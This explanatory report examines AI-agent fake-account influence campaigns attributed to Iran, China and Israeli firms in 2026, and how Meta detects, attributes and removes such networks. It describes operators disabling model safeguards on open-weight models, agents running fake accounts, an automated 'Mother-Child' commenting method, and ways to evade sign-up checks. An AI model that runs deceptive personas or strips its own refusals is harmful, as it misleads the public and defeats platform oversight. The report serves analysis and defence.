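# How platforms and the US government responded to the AI-agent fake-account networks reported in September 2026

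## What the New York Times reported in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had used artificial intelligence to run fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok with very little human work. The operators had built their software on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Unnamed US officials and security researchers told the paper that these campaigns were among the first of their kind. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already disclosed a closely matching Iranian network on 27 August.

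### Fake accounts, agents and open-weight models

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. It usually relies on fake accounts, which are profiles for people who do not exist. A government may run them to inflame an argument in a rival country. Private firms also run them for paying clients, which researchers call influence-for-hire. It is uncertain whether these operations change minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

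Until recently, someone who wanted to run many fake accounts could use a script or hire people. A script is a short program that posts prepared text at set times or reposts anything with a certain hashtag. It is cheap, but it cannot answer a question, and its accounts tend to repeat each other. People write better but have to be paid. Adelson (2026) notes in *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous*, a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site ynet, that earlier foreign campaigns had to employ whole teams of "trolls" to write the texts and manage the accounts.

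Fake-account networks first used language models as writing aids. In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first report on the problem. Operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its tools to write comments in several languages, make up names and biographies for fake accounts, draw cartoons and debug code, according to Michigan Public (2024). When models are used this way, a person or a script still has to post what they write.

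An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that operates software and carries out a series of tasks without step-by-step instructions. Suppose an operator tells it to run a profile as a student in Ohio who cares about immigration. The agent opens the app, then repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result. It can fill in a sign-up form, write a post, and reply to a stranger whose comment no script could have anticipated. An agent-run account is one whose sign-up, posts or replies an agent handles in this way.

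A program can use a language model to write every comment and still follow a fixed rule about where and when to comment. Its output may look much like an agent's, even though the program does no planning. News reports about "AI bots" often don't specify whether the bots were agents or programs of this kind.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine what it produces. News reports, including the Times article, usually call these models "open-source". The models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Customers send requests to the company's servers, so the company can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Nobody can do that to someone running an open-weight model on a private server. Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone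 who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

### The four campaigns

Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that operators used Chinese open-weight models to make agents and released hundreds of them. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on the four platforms and quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents backed by Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages. The officials added that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account or manipulating a discussion.

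This claim is narrower than the headline. The officials said "one of the first times" only about agents that ran on Chinese models, and they described human interaction as minimal, not absent. Some retellings dropped these qualifications. Adelson wrote of a new type of bot army that no longer needs a human operator in the background, while *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary on the site ChinaTechNews, kept to "limited human input". Somebody still had to pick the targets and start the agents. The sources also called the campaigns crude.

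ChinaTechNews republished a longer text of the article on 4 October as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). This version reports that US intelligence, large technology companies and security experts concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed and traced the other two to private companies in Israel.

The Iranian campaign troubled the officials and researchers most because it targeted Americans. Its accounts posed as ordinary people in major US cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread popular memes and anti-Republican views. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

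Almost all of this also appears in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), published on 27 August: the supposed Americans in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, the anti-Republican memes, the tagged journalists, and about 79,400 followers on Instagram. The match suggests that the Times and Meta were describing the same network. This is an inference, but it is hard to see another explanation. The two accounts differ on the technology. Meta told Axios that the operators had used AI to create some of the content, such as memes, and Axios judged the tactics not especially novel. The claim that agents opened and ran these accounts comes from the Times's sources, not from Axios.

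Very little is public about the Chinese campaign. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* reports only one finding specific to it, that it was state-backed. The article doesn't give a target country, a topic or a number of accounts, and it doesn't name an agency or contractor. Its other findings come from what the sources said about all four campaigns together, and some may not apply to the Chinese one, since the safeguards were off only in "most" cases. All four campaigns reportedly used Chinese models, but anyone can download those, so a fake account's use of one is not evidence that China runs the account.

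One of the two Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker blacklisted by the United States. According to the Times's sources, IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts across the four platforms over the summer. The accounts joined discussions of Israel's October elections and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) puts the number of accounts at roughly 1,000 and identifies the model as DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese open-weight model. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and calls the work defensive research. But its co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed that the company had handed accounts over to autonomous agents, so in this case the claim about agents has a named source inside the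 operation. Sellek also said the company had bought the accounts. If so, the agents did not open them and therefore did not handle "every stage" of this campaign.

The other Israeli campaign is harder to identify. IsraelInfo's *China, Iran and Israel Are Building Autonomous Bot Armies* (2026), a Russian-language summary, cites the Times as saying that commercial companies with no tie to the state ran the Israeli experiments. It also mentions that Israel appeared in Meta's latest threat report. That report, *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), describes an Israeli network that Meta judged to be influence-for-hire, probably for several clients. Clusters of automated fake accounts used AI to mass-produce relevant comments under the network's main accounts, which made those accounts look popular and increased their reach.

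This may be the second campaign, but Meta named no company, and only the resemblance connects the two. It is probably not IntelEye's work, because the audiences Meta listed include France, Australia, Togo and the United States but not Israel. Meta's technical description also fits poorly with the Times's account. Meta wrote that the operators had connected their system to an AI platform's API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. That sounds more like a hosted service than a model on the operators' own machines. Automated commenting of this sort also does not require an agent.

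### The sourcing

The US officials spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss sensitive issues publicly. The security researchers "with knowledge of the efforts" were also unnamed. For IntelEye, Frenkel and colleagues relied on two people who knew of the campaign and a US security official who had been briefed on it. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* cites no government document or list of accounts, so outside researchers can check the officials' version only against what the companies have published.

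Meta's August report was the main published support for the Times article, which stated Meta's findings rather more strongly than Meta had. According to the article, Meta said that AI was now part of automated systems that produce and distribute content with "minimal human intervention". Meta had written that the developments it observed "suggest a transition" to such systems, with minimal human intervention "per unit of output". Under that wording, a person could still work all day while spending only a few seconds on each comment.

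Elsewhere in the same report, Meta discussed agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, carry out multi-step tasks and adapt to feedback. It called their rapid growth a qualitative shift that its defenses must be ready for, but said it had not yet seen threat actors use these capabilities extensively at scale. Meta, which owns two of the four platforms, described the threat considerably more mildly than the officials did three weeks later. Both accounts can be true if the campaigns were small, or if officials knew things that Meta did not when it wrote. The Times also wrote that Meta had identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns "without providing details", but Meta's report gave the number of accounts, the target countries and the commenting technique for the Israeli network.

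Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, was one of two outside experts who commented under their own names. He noted that people had misused agents from companies like OpenAI before, with Iran doing so as early as August 2024. In his view, open models allow a new level of autonomy. Frenkel and colleagues attributed this to the models running on private hardware, where no company can shut them down. Autonomy in this sense means that the operator is independent of the developer. The word "autonomous" in the headline suggests that the software acted without the operator, but this kind of autonomy doesn't show how much it did so. Private hardware also doesn't protect the fake accounts, which are on the servers of Meta, X and TikTok. Those companies can remove the accounts whatever model is writing the posts.

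Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected agent-led campaigns to become more common as the technology spreads. Crichton told the Times, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post reproduced, that besides adding scale, agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". If that is right, defenders can rely less on the telltale patterns that made scripted accounts easier to detect. However, campaigns that the sources called crude are weak evidence of that ability. In the quoted remarks, neither expert describes first-hand knowledge of the four campaigns.

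### Timeline, from early 2026 to the US midterms

Meta disclosed the Iranian network 22 days before the article appeared, so the disclosure could not have been a reaction to it.

- 11 March 2026: Meta publishes its previous threat report, a date it gives in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covers an earlier Iranian network on Instagram from Meta's findings. Its operators had invented a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, and used a second layer of accounts to amplify the posts.
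- January to June 2026: The Iranian accounts in the Times article are active. Most of the investigations and removals in Meta's August report also date from these months.
- Summer 2026: IntelEye's agents are at work, according to the Times's sources.
- 27 August 2026: Meta publishes its new threat report, and Axios reports the removal of 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that Meta had linked to Iran. A Meta spokesperson says the company has shared information about the operation with US law enforcement.
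- 18 September 2026: The Times publishes its article. Some of the officials it quotes worry that someone could aim similar campaigns at American voters before the midterms.
- 6 October 2026: TikTok confirms that it removed more than 45,000 videos between June and September for breaking its election rules ahead of the Israeli vote, as well as 1,431 accounts that impersonated Israeli candidates and officials, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026).
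- 8 October 2026: OpenAI discloses Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, a closed model. The Russian operatives had even used it to write updates for their bosses, as reported by Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.
- 15 October 2026: A Bloomberg report appears on foreign use of AI before the midterms. Russia had been the most aggressive so far, with China and Iran also active, two people told Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*. It was not clear that any of them were yet turning AI-planned propaganda campaigns on the midterms.
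- 27 October 2026: Israel's national elections.
- 3 November 2026: The US midterm elections.

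## How Meta finds, attributes and removes a network of fake accounts

Meta removed the Iranian network it disclosed on 27 August for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), its term for networks of accounts that work together and use false identities to mislead people. An investigation usually starts with a few suspicious accounts or a tip. Investigators then look for connected accounts, try to work out who runs them, and remove the whole network, which the industry calls a takedown. Meta publishes an outline of these steps but not the exact signals and thresholds it uses, presumably because the operators could use them to avoid detection.

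### A rule about behavior

Under Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, an operation counts as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) when false identities are central to it and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the rule "agnostic of content or ideology", so a network can break it without posting anything false. For example, one Russian network in the August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. Someone who posts Kremlin talking points under their own name is not engaged in CIB.

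According to the policy's change log, the definition once also required an operation to "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has deleted that condition, so it no longer needs to show that an operation has a political aim. It has also dropped a separate category for operations it could attribute to a government.

A rule about behavior is more useful now that AI models write the posts. If Meta enforced against the text, it would have to decide whether a comment was false or machine-written. Neither would be strong evidence that an account was fake, because many genuine users post false things and many use AI to help them write. Every CIB network that Meta described in August used generative AI in some identifiable way, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. Meta wrote that it had found these networks through behavioral signals (what accounts do, such as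 when and where they post), technical indicators and the links between accounts. For example, if forty accounts all ran from the same phone, that link would remain however well the posts were written. Agents might also learn to vary their behavior, which would be harder to counter.

The posts can still serve as evidence. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one cluster of accounts posted identical narratives in very short succession, which Meta took as a sign of scripting. The accounts broke the rules by using false identities, but the repeated text helped to show that they were connected. If an AI model had reworded every post, that clue would have been missing.

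### Checks at sign-up

Most fake accounts never reach an investigator. Schultz (2019), then Facebook's vice president of analytics, described the company's automated checks in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* Facebook blocks some attempts to create accounts, for example by refusing connections from certain IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Software then checks each new account for suspicious email addresses, suspicious actions and similarities to accounts that Facebook has already removed. Most of the fake accounts that Facebook removed at the time were gone within minutes. An account that shows none of these signs stays up until its later behavior or a user's report gives Facebook a reason to look again.

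Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the European Union's disinformation code. These figures exclude the attempts to create fake accounts that Meta blocked in advance, which run to millions a day according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Meta estimated that fake accounts still made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

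Schultz warned against reading much into such totals, because crude attacks dominate them. A spammer who tries to register a million accounts from one address adds a million to the count, though no user ever sees them. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* says the company found 99.9% of the fourth-quarter fakes before anyone reported them. That figure is a share of the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

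Careful operators get past these checks by using proxy servers, which relay their traffic through another country, and devices with no history of abuse. One Russian network in Meta's August report registered its accounts with phone numbers from the places where its invented people supposedly lived.

The checks also catch genuine people. Schultz gave the examples of teenagers who send many messages and older people who behave oddly because they are new to the internet. Facebook gave doubtful accounts time to prove they were genuine, accepting that some fakes would survive. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI.

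The first-half edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision, Meta's measure of over-enforcement, as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If precision has its usual meaning, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, then about one action in eleven on Facebook was wrong. These averages cover Meta's enforcement in general, so they don't give an error rate for CIB takedowns, which human investigators prepare.

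### Accounts made in advance

An operator can avoid the sign-up checks by buying an account that has already passed them. Account farms create profiles in bulk to sell. Meta believes that some of the fake profiles in a network run from France and Spain came from such farms, and IntelEye's co-founder said that his company had also bought its accounts. Buyers pay partly for an account's age, because a year-old profile looks more like a real person's than one created yesterday in a large batch.

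Meta's main example of this supply is a stock of more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Someone used a script to create them in bursts, then left them almost entirely unused. Meta thinks they were probably being kept for later use as "pre-aged inventory". It suspects that one group made the accounts and another would have used them, but it couldn't rule out a single operator doing both.

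Dormant accounts are hard to catch because they post little or nothing and have few connections, which leaves almost no behavior for Meta's usual classifiers to analyze. Unusual patterns at registration helped expose these accounts, and so did their names, which a program had generated in Hindi script without regard for how the language works. One name was an unpronounceable string of repeated consonants, which Meta compared to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK". The next supplier could avoid this mistake, since any current language model can produce a list of plausible Hindi names.

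Meta removed the stockpile under its fraud and scam policies and described it as inventory for scammers. It reported no link to an influence operation. The case is evidence that someone can register hundreds of thousands of accounts and keep them on the platform for a while, but the intended buyers are unknown.

Some operators age their own accounts. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network set up Facebook Pages, which are public profiles for organisations and media brands, and left some dormant. It had created some of these months ahead and filled them with legitimate news. The Pages' age made them look more credible. Shortly before the campaign, the operators renamed them all at the same time, which is the kind of coordinated behavior that investigators look for.

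### From a lead to a network

A Meta investigation may start with a lead from the company's automated systems, from its analysts watching a region, or from another company, a researcher or a government. When the lead comes from outside, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) commits the company to investigating independently before it acts, which protects users from another organisation's mistakes. A careful network may continue undetected if nobody is watching its region and nobody sends a tip.

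The March report contains Meta's fullest account of a single case, the Iranian network with the invented political scientist and the Albanian cartoonist. Analysts were already investigating suspected CIB in the region, and automated systems had detected the operation early. The operators had tried to conceal their activity by using clean devices and cloud or proxy connections, but Meta overcame this by combining technical traces with behavior patterns the accounts shared.

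The network's few "creator" accounts had detailed biographies and published original posts, which a larger tier of simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on. An investigator who finds one creator can check which amplifiers keep boosting its posts, then see which other accounts those amplifiers boost. Meta eventually identified 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts, but engagement from authentic communities was negligible. Meta presented the operation as caught in its infancy, which was true on Instagram, but it had been running on X since 2024.

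Expansion can stop too soon and miss a group of accounts with its own devices and topics, or go too far and include real people who aren't part of the network. A sincere activist who reposts a creator every day looks much like an amplifier, and these operators deliberately mixed with real people by resharing and tagging well-known pro-Palestinian voices. A connection to the network is therefore not enough to show that an account belongs to it. Under Meta's policy, when operators have taken over or infiltrated a genuine community, Meta may remove the operators and let the uninvolved members stay.

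### Attribution

Attribution means identifying who runs a network. Meta can remove the accounts without it, because an account for an invented student in Ohio is fake no matter who is paying for it. To label a network "foreign interference", Meta only has to establish that the operators and their audience are in different countries.

Meta publishes little of the evidence behind its attributions, so their exact wording matters. Meta attributed one network in March to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military, and another "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator that has worked on government-related contracts. More often it reports only "links to individuals" in a country. Meta reported that the Iranian network aimed at Americans had "links to actors in Iran", but it did not say the Iranian state was behind the network. That finding comes from the Times's sources.

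Operators' locations and payment records can also mislead investigators. The network run from France and Spain spread pro-Russian messages in France and West and Central Africa. Meta concluded that its operators were freelancers, probably hired by Russians who wanted to hide its origin. A Chinese network aimed at Taiwan paid for its ads partly in Taiwan dollars, which Meta thought was probably an attempt to look more legitimate.

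### Removal, publication and return

Once investigators have mapped a network, Meta disables its accounts, Pages and Groups and takes down its ads. Doing this all at once makes sense, because if Meta removed one account a day, the operators would notice and could move the rest to new devices. But Meta can only remove what is on its own services, and most of the networks in its August report were also active elsewhere.

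Meta discloses removals much later, in threat reports that it used to issue quarterly and now issues twice a year. The March report covered CIB networks that Meta had removed between October and December 2025, so outsiders may have waited more than five months to read about some of them. The case summaries in the August report generally don't give removal dates, so outsiders can't work out how long most of those networks lasted.

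Along with the reports, Meta posts threat indicators, such as web domains and account names, on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, to help others find the same operation. For example, if a network has been sending people to a fake news site, another platform can search its own posts for links to that site and investigate whoever shared them. Indicators can become outdated, however, because operations set up new sites. Meta describes Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, as constantly regenerating its network of spoofed websites. For researchers, Meta also keeps an archive of formerly public content from the networks it has removed, which only vetted people can use.

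Operators tend to come back after a removal. When Meta removed the two-tier Iranian network, the people behind it quickly began to create new Instagram accounts. One group of accounts commented on protests inside Iran, while the others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, probably in reserve. Meta's automated systems removed some of these accounts, and its staff removed the others they could link to the operation. The removal of the original network was still a setback for the operators, because the new accounts were cruder and had less developed biographies. AI agents could reduce that setback if they can write and maintain a hundred convincing biographies without extra staff.

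Doppelganger has survived many more removals. Its activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026, then resumed in March with Hungary as a new target. By late May it was again targeting its usual audiences in France and Germany. Meta admits that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat, although it says its systems block most of Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them.

### A tip from OpenAI: the International Burke Institute

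In the case of the International Burke Institute, two companies each held part of the evidence. The institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that purported to measure how independent each country really was. It claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts.

OpenAI came across the campaign while investigating AI-generated social media posts. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. Unlike social media platforms, OpenAI could see the operators' instructions to ChatGPT. The operators wrote in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hints that they were Russian. They also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location,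 because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia.

OpenAI then looked at the institute's website, most of which had little to do with ChatGPT. It checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online. One, about migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language.

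Meta found the network on its own platforms after reviewing information from OpenAI. It removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, and reported links to actors in Russia. OpenAI had traced posts to Facebook, X, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. Meta also found the operation on Instagram, where invented analysts and former government employees had AI-generated profile photos and appeared in videos speaking to the camera. Meta's advertising records showed about $6,400 of spending in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta published indicators so that others could search for the network.

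Despite this effort, about 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram profiles. The operation did better on Telegram, where OpenAI found channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta's figures alone therefore understate the campaign's reach, though OpenAI also thought its immediate impact was limited.

OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They may have been participants or believed that the institute was genuine.

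Meta also sends tips to OpenAI. In March, Meta described a Russian network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa. It had shared the details with OpenAI, which then investigated and removed the same operators from its services. Such exchanges only work when the operators use a model hosted by a company. If the people behind the Burke Institute had run an open-weight model themselves, Meta would have needed another lead.

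### Meta's running totals

Since its public reporting began, Meta has attributed 53 networks of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. The networks it has disrupted came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France.

These counts include only the networks that Meta found and removed. They are good evidence that operators in Russia and Iran have kept trying for years, but a poor guide to how many operations each country runs. Investigators find more networks where they look more and get more tips, and they are least likely to find the most skilful operators. The 14 Chinese networks therefore don't show that China runs about a quarter as many operations as Russia.

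The totals also don't reflect the size of each network. The Burke Institute network, with about 200 Page followers, counts as one network, as does the operation run from France and Spain, whose Pages had about 184,200 followers. Meta doesn't explain whether the operation in France and Spain counts towards Russia's total or only towards those of the countries where the freelancers worked. It is also unclear how Meta counts Doppelganger, which has split into several smaller campaigns run by the same people.

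These figures leave out much of Meta's enforcement. Gleicher (2020), then the company's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that it routinely acted against deceptive behavior that did not rise to the level of CIB. The figures also exclude the Pakistani stockpile, because Meta treated it as fraud. The count of CIB networks could therefore stay flat even if the supply of ready-made accounts grew rapidly.

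## The networks Meta disclosed in August 2026

Meta's August threat report contains nine case studies of influence networks and a longer account of the Russian campaign Doppelganger. Two of the nine are relevant to the Times article. One is an Iranian network aimed at Americans, probably the same campaign the Times described three weeks later. The other is an Israeli influence-for-hire network, which had about 36 times as many accounts but received much less attention in the American press.

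### The Iranian network aimed at Americans

Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta listed no Pages, Groups or advertising for this network, so it apparently grew through unpaid posts.

Some of the accounts belonged to the invented American activists, students and graphic designers. The operators used these personas to contact real Americans and to manage the other accounts, which were "civic meme accounts". According to Axios, people followed the meme accounts rather than the personas. This makes sense, because funny memes can attract people who would be unlikely to follow a stranger and who never ask who runs the account.

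The personas were more useful for approaching people. Besides tagging journalists and politicians, they sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets proposing to make content together. If anyone had accepted, the network's posts could have reached a much larger audience with a real person's name attached. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these attempts succeeded and called the network's engagement "meaningful but limited". Meta estimated the network's reach as "moderate", a better result than most state-backed campaigns achieve.

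To hide their location, the operators connected only through proxy or hosting services in the United States and Canada. This disguise is imperfect because hosting addresses belong to data centres, while most people connect from a home, a campus or a phone. But many genuine users also connect through data centres when they use a VPN, so relying on this clue alone would produce many false positives. Meta did not say which clues exposed the network and credited only "an internal investigation".

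### Meta's account beside the Times's

The table compares Meta's description with the one the Times's sources gave, as summarised in The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) and other retellings.

| Point | Meta, 27 August | The Times's sources, 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | About 79,400, on Instagram | Nearly 80,000 |
| Period | No dates for this network; the report mostly covers the first half of 2026 | First half of 2026 |
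| Personas | Activists, students and designers in three US cities | Ordinary Americans in major cities |
| People approached | Journalists, politicians, news outlets | Journalists and politicians |
| Content | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration, Israel and the Palestinians | Memes, anti-Republican views |
| Size | 35 accounts | No figure for Iran; hundreds of agents across the campaigns |
| Platforms | Facebook and Instagram | Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, for the campaigns together |
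| Who ran the accounts | "Operators" | AI agents |
| Use of AI | Made some of the content | Opened accounts, posted and coordinated messages |
| Model | None named | Chinese open-weight models |
| Sponsor | "Actors in Iran" | The Iranian state |

The first five rows match well enough that the Times and Meta were probably describing the same network. The follower count alone wouldn't show this, because another Iranian network in Meta's report, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, had about 77,200 Instagram followers, which a reporter could also round to "nearly 80,000". But that network posed as Azerbaijani news outlets, and only the one aimed at the United States also fits the personas, the tagging and the anti-Republican memes. The period is the weakest match, since Meta didn't say when these 35 accounts were active. The match is still an inference, because the Times's sources gave no usernames to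 compare with Meta's.

The matching follower count also gives only limited support to the Times's other claims. Meta had shared information about the network with US law enforcement and then published its findings, so the officials or the reporters could have taken the count from Meta. The match helps to identify the network, but it doesn't corroborate the claim that agents ran it.

### Why the two accounts differ on autonomy

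Meta's use of the word "operators" is weak evidence that people rather than AI agents ran the Iranian network's accounts, because Meta also uses it for the people behind the Israeli network, whose commenting accounts it describes as automated. The stronger evidence is that Meta pointed out the automation in the Israeli network, and even used it to illustrate a wider trend, but reported nothing similar about the Iranian one. Fake Americans run by software shortly before the midterms would have been the most newsworthy finding in the report, so Meta probably had no evidence of agents in the Iranian network, or not enough to publish.

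US officials may have had better evidence than Meta. Meta can see an account's logins, devices and posts, but not the computer on which someone writes the posts. An intelligence agency with access to that computer could read the instructions given to an agent and identify the model. This would explain why the officials could say that the models were Chinese and that the operators had switched off safeguards, both of which are hard to establish from Instagram posts. However, agencies seldom publish this kind of evidence, so outsiders may never be able to check it.

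The agents could also have been working mainly on X and TikTok, where Meta has no access to account data, but two details count against this explanation. Meta noted activity on other platforms or messaging services in six of its nine case studies, but not in this one. The Times's follower count also nearly equals Meta's count for Instagram alone, so if there was a large audience on X or TikTok, the Times's sources left it out.

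A third possibility is that the Times's sources described several campaigns together, so some of what they said about agents may not apply to the Iranian one. The Express Tribune does call the Iranian profiles "AI-generated accounts", but that could mean that an agent registered and ran the accounts. It could also mean that a person registered them and filled them with AI-made pictures, in which case Meta and the Times barely disagree.

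Officials may also have combined separate Iranian networks. The network Meta disclosed in March used its invented experts to befriend US users before introducing political messages, according to The Record. Its operators later rebuilt it with new accounts, some of which posed as Americans. If officials treated all of this as one Iranian effort, they might have had evidence of AI agents in one part and quoted the follower count of another.

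Finally, someone may have overstated the claim. Both accounts became stronger as others retold them. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) ran the headline *US Intelligence Dismantles an Iranian Network of "AI Agents"*, although the only removal on record is Meta's. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* changed Meta's "actors in Iran" to an "Iranian regime-linked network". Because these errors came from people retelling the story, they aren't evidence that the officials exaggerated, but they make it more plausible that a finding about AI-made content could turn into one about AI-run accounts somewhere between an analyst and a newspaper.

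The officials seem unlikely to have simply exaggerated, because they gave technical details that Meta had not published, and IntelEye confirmed some of them for its own accounts. More plausibly, they knew about agents, but their general description fits some of the campaigns better than the Iranian one. Agents would also have saved the Iranian operators little work, since a few people with a chatbot can run 35 accounts. If agents did run them, the operators were probably testing the method.

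### What evidence would decide between the explanations

The best evidence would be the operators' own records of the instructions they gave the software and what it did. OpenAI had something close to this in the Burke Institute case, but when operators run an open-weight model privately, those records stay on their machines. The US government might have obtained them, but Meta almost certainly did not.

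Meta's sign-up data could also show whether the 35 accounts were created in a rapid, uniform sequence, as they might be if a program had made them, or had changed hands, as bought accounts do. Activity times could help too. Accounts that are inactive at night in Iran and on Iranian holidays are probably run by people, while accounts that reply to strangers within seconds at any hour probably aren't. But a person can schedule posts and an agent can wait before it replies, so timing would be weaker evidence than the operators' files.

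If the officials released a list of usernames, researchers with access to Meta's archive of removed content could check how many were among Meta's 35. This would help show whether the officials had combined several networks. If most of the accounts were on X or TikTok, or belonged to the rebuilt March network, the Times's description and Meta's could both be accurate. If the lists were identical, either Meta missed the agents or the officials were wrong about them. Meta could also help by saying whether it looked for signs of agents in this network and what it found.

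### The Israeli network and its "Mother-Child" method

The evidence of automation is much stronger for the Israeli operation, because Meta itself reported it. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 32,500 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 248,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The network was also on TikTok, X and its own websites. Meta found links to people in Israel.

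The network promoted a wide range of political causes, which fits Meta's judgment that it worked for several clients. Its accounts posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and spread anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim messages in France, Britain and Australia. Before France's municipal elections in 2026, the operators invented brands that criticised candidates and warned of the "Islamization" of the country. They also targeted the New York mayoral campaign with a small cluster of bots that commented on Facebook and posted in local Groups.

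The operators used the same method everywhere and called it "Mother-Child". The mothers were presumably the main accounts, which posed as local news sources, civic groups, religious organisations or activists. The children were clusters of cheap automated accounts used to comment on the mothers' posts.

Suppose a mother account poses as a local news outlet in a French town and publishes an attack on a candidate for mayor. A program sends the post's text to an AI model with a prompt for twenty short comments from different kinds of residents. The model might return an angry comment, a worried one and a question about the candidate's record. Twenty child accounts then publish the comments. Instagram and Facebook tend to show a post to more people when it gets a lot of engagement, so the comments can help it reach users who have never heard of the account. Those users see what looks like a busy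 local argument, and some may join it or follow the mother account.

Fake engagement long predates language models, but the comments used to be generic. Readers and filters for repeated text can easily spot fifty accounts that all write "So true!" Meta wrote that the Israeli network's comments were "contextually relevant", meaning they responded to the content of the post. Writing such comments by hand for more than a thousand accounts would take a large staff, while generating them with a language model costs very little per comment.

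The method may have replaced advertising. The Israeli network spent only about $100 on ads, while the operation run from France and Spain spent about $21,400 and had a smaller following. But Meta didn't measure how many of the Israeli network's followers came because of the comments. Some may have followed because they liked the posts, and some may have been fake.

The Israeli network shows that automated AI commenting had reached a fairly large scale by 2026. It doesn't confirm that software was planning campaigns, because such commenting doesn't require an agent.

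### Followers per account

The Iranian network looks far more successful than the Israeli one when measured by followers per Instagram account. It had about 2,600 followers per account, and the Israeli network had about 240.

Most of that difference could come from how the networks were built. Child accounts exist to comment and don't need followers, but they still count in the Israeli total. Meta didn't say how many of the 1,044 accounts were mother accounts. If there were fewer than about 97, the average mother account had more followers than the average Iranian account. The Iranian figure has a similar problem, because the 31 accounts probably included personas as well as the meme accounts that people followed. A fair comparison would use only the main accounts in each network, but Meta didn't publish those numbers.

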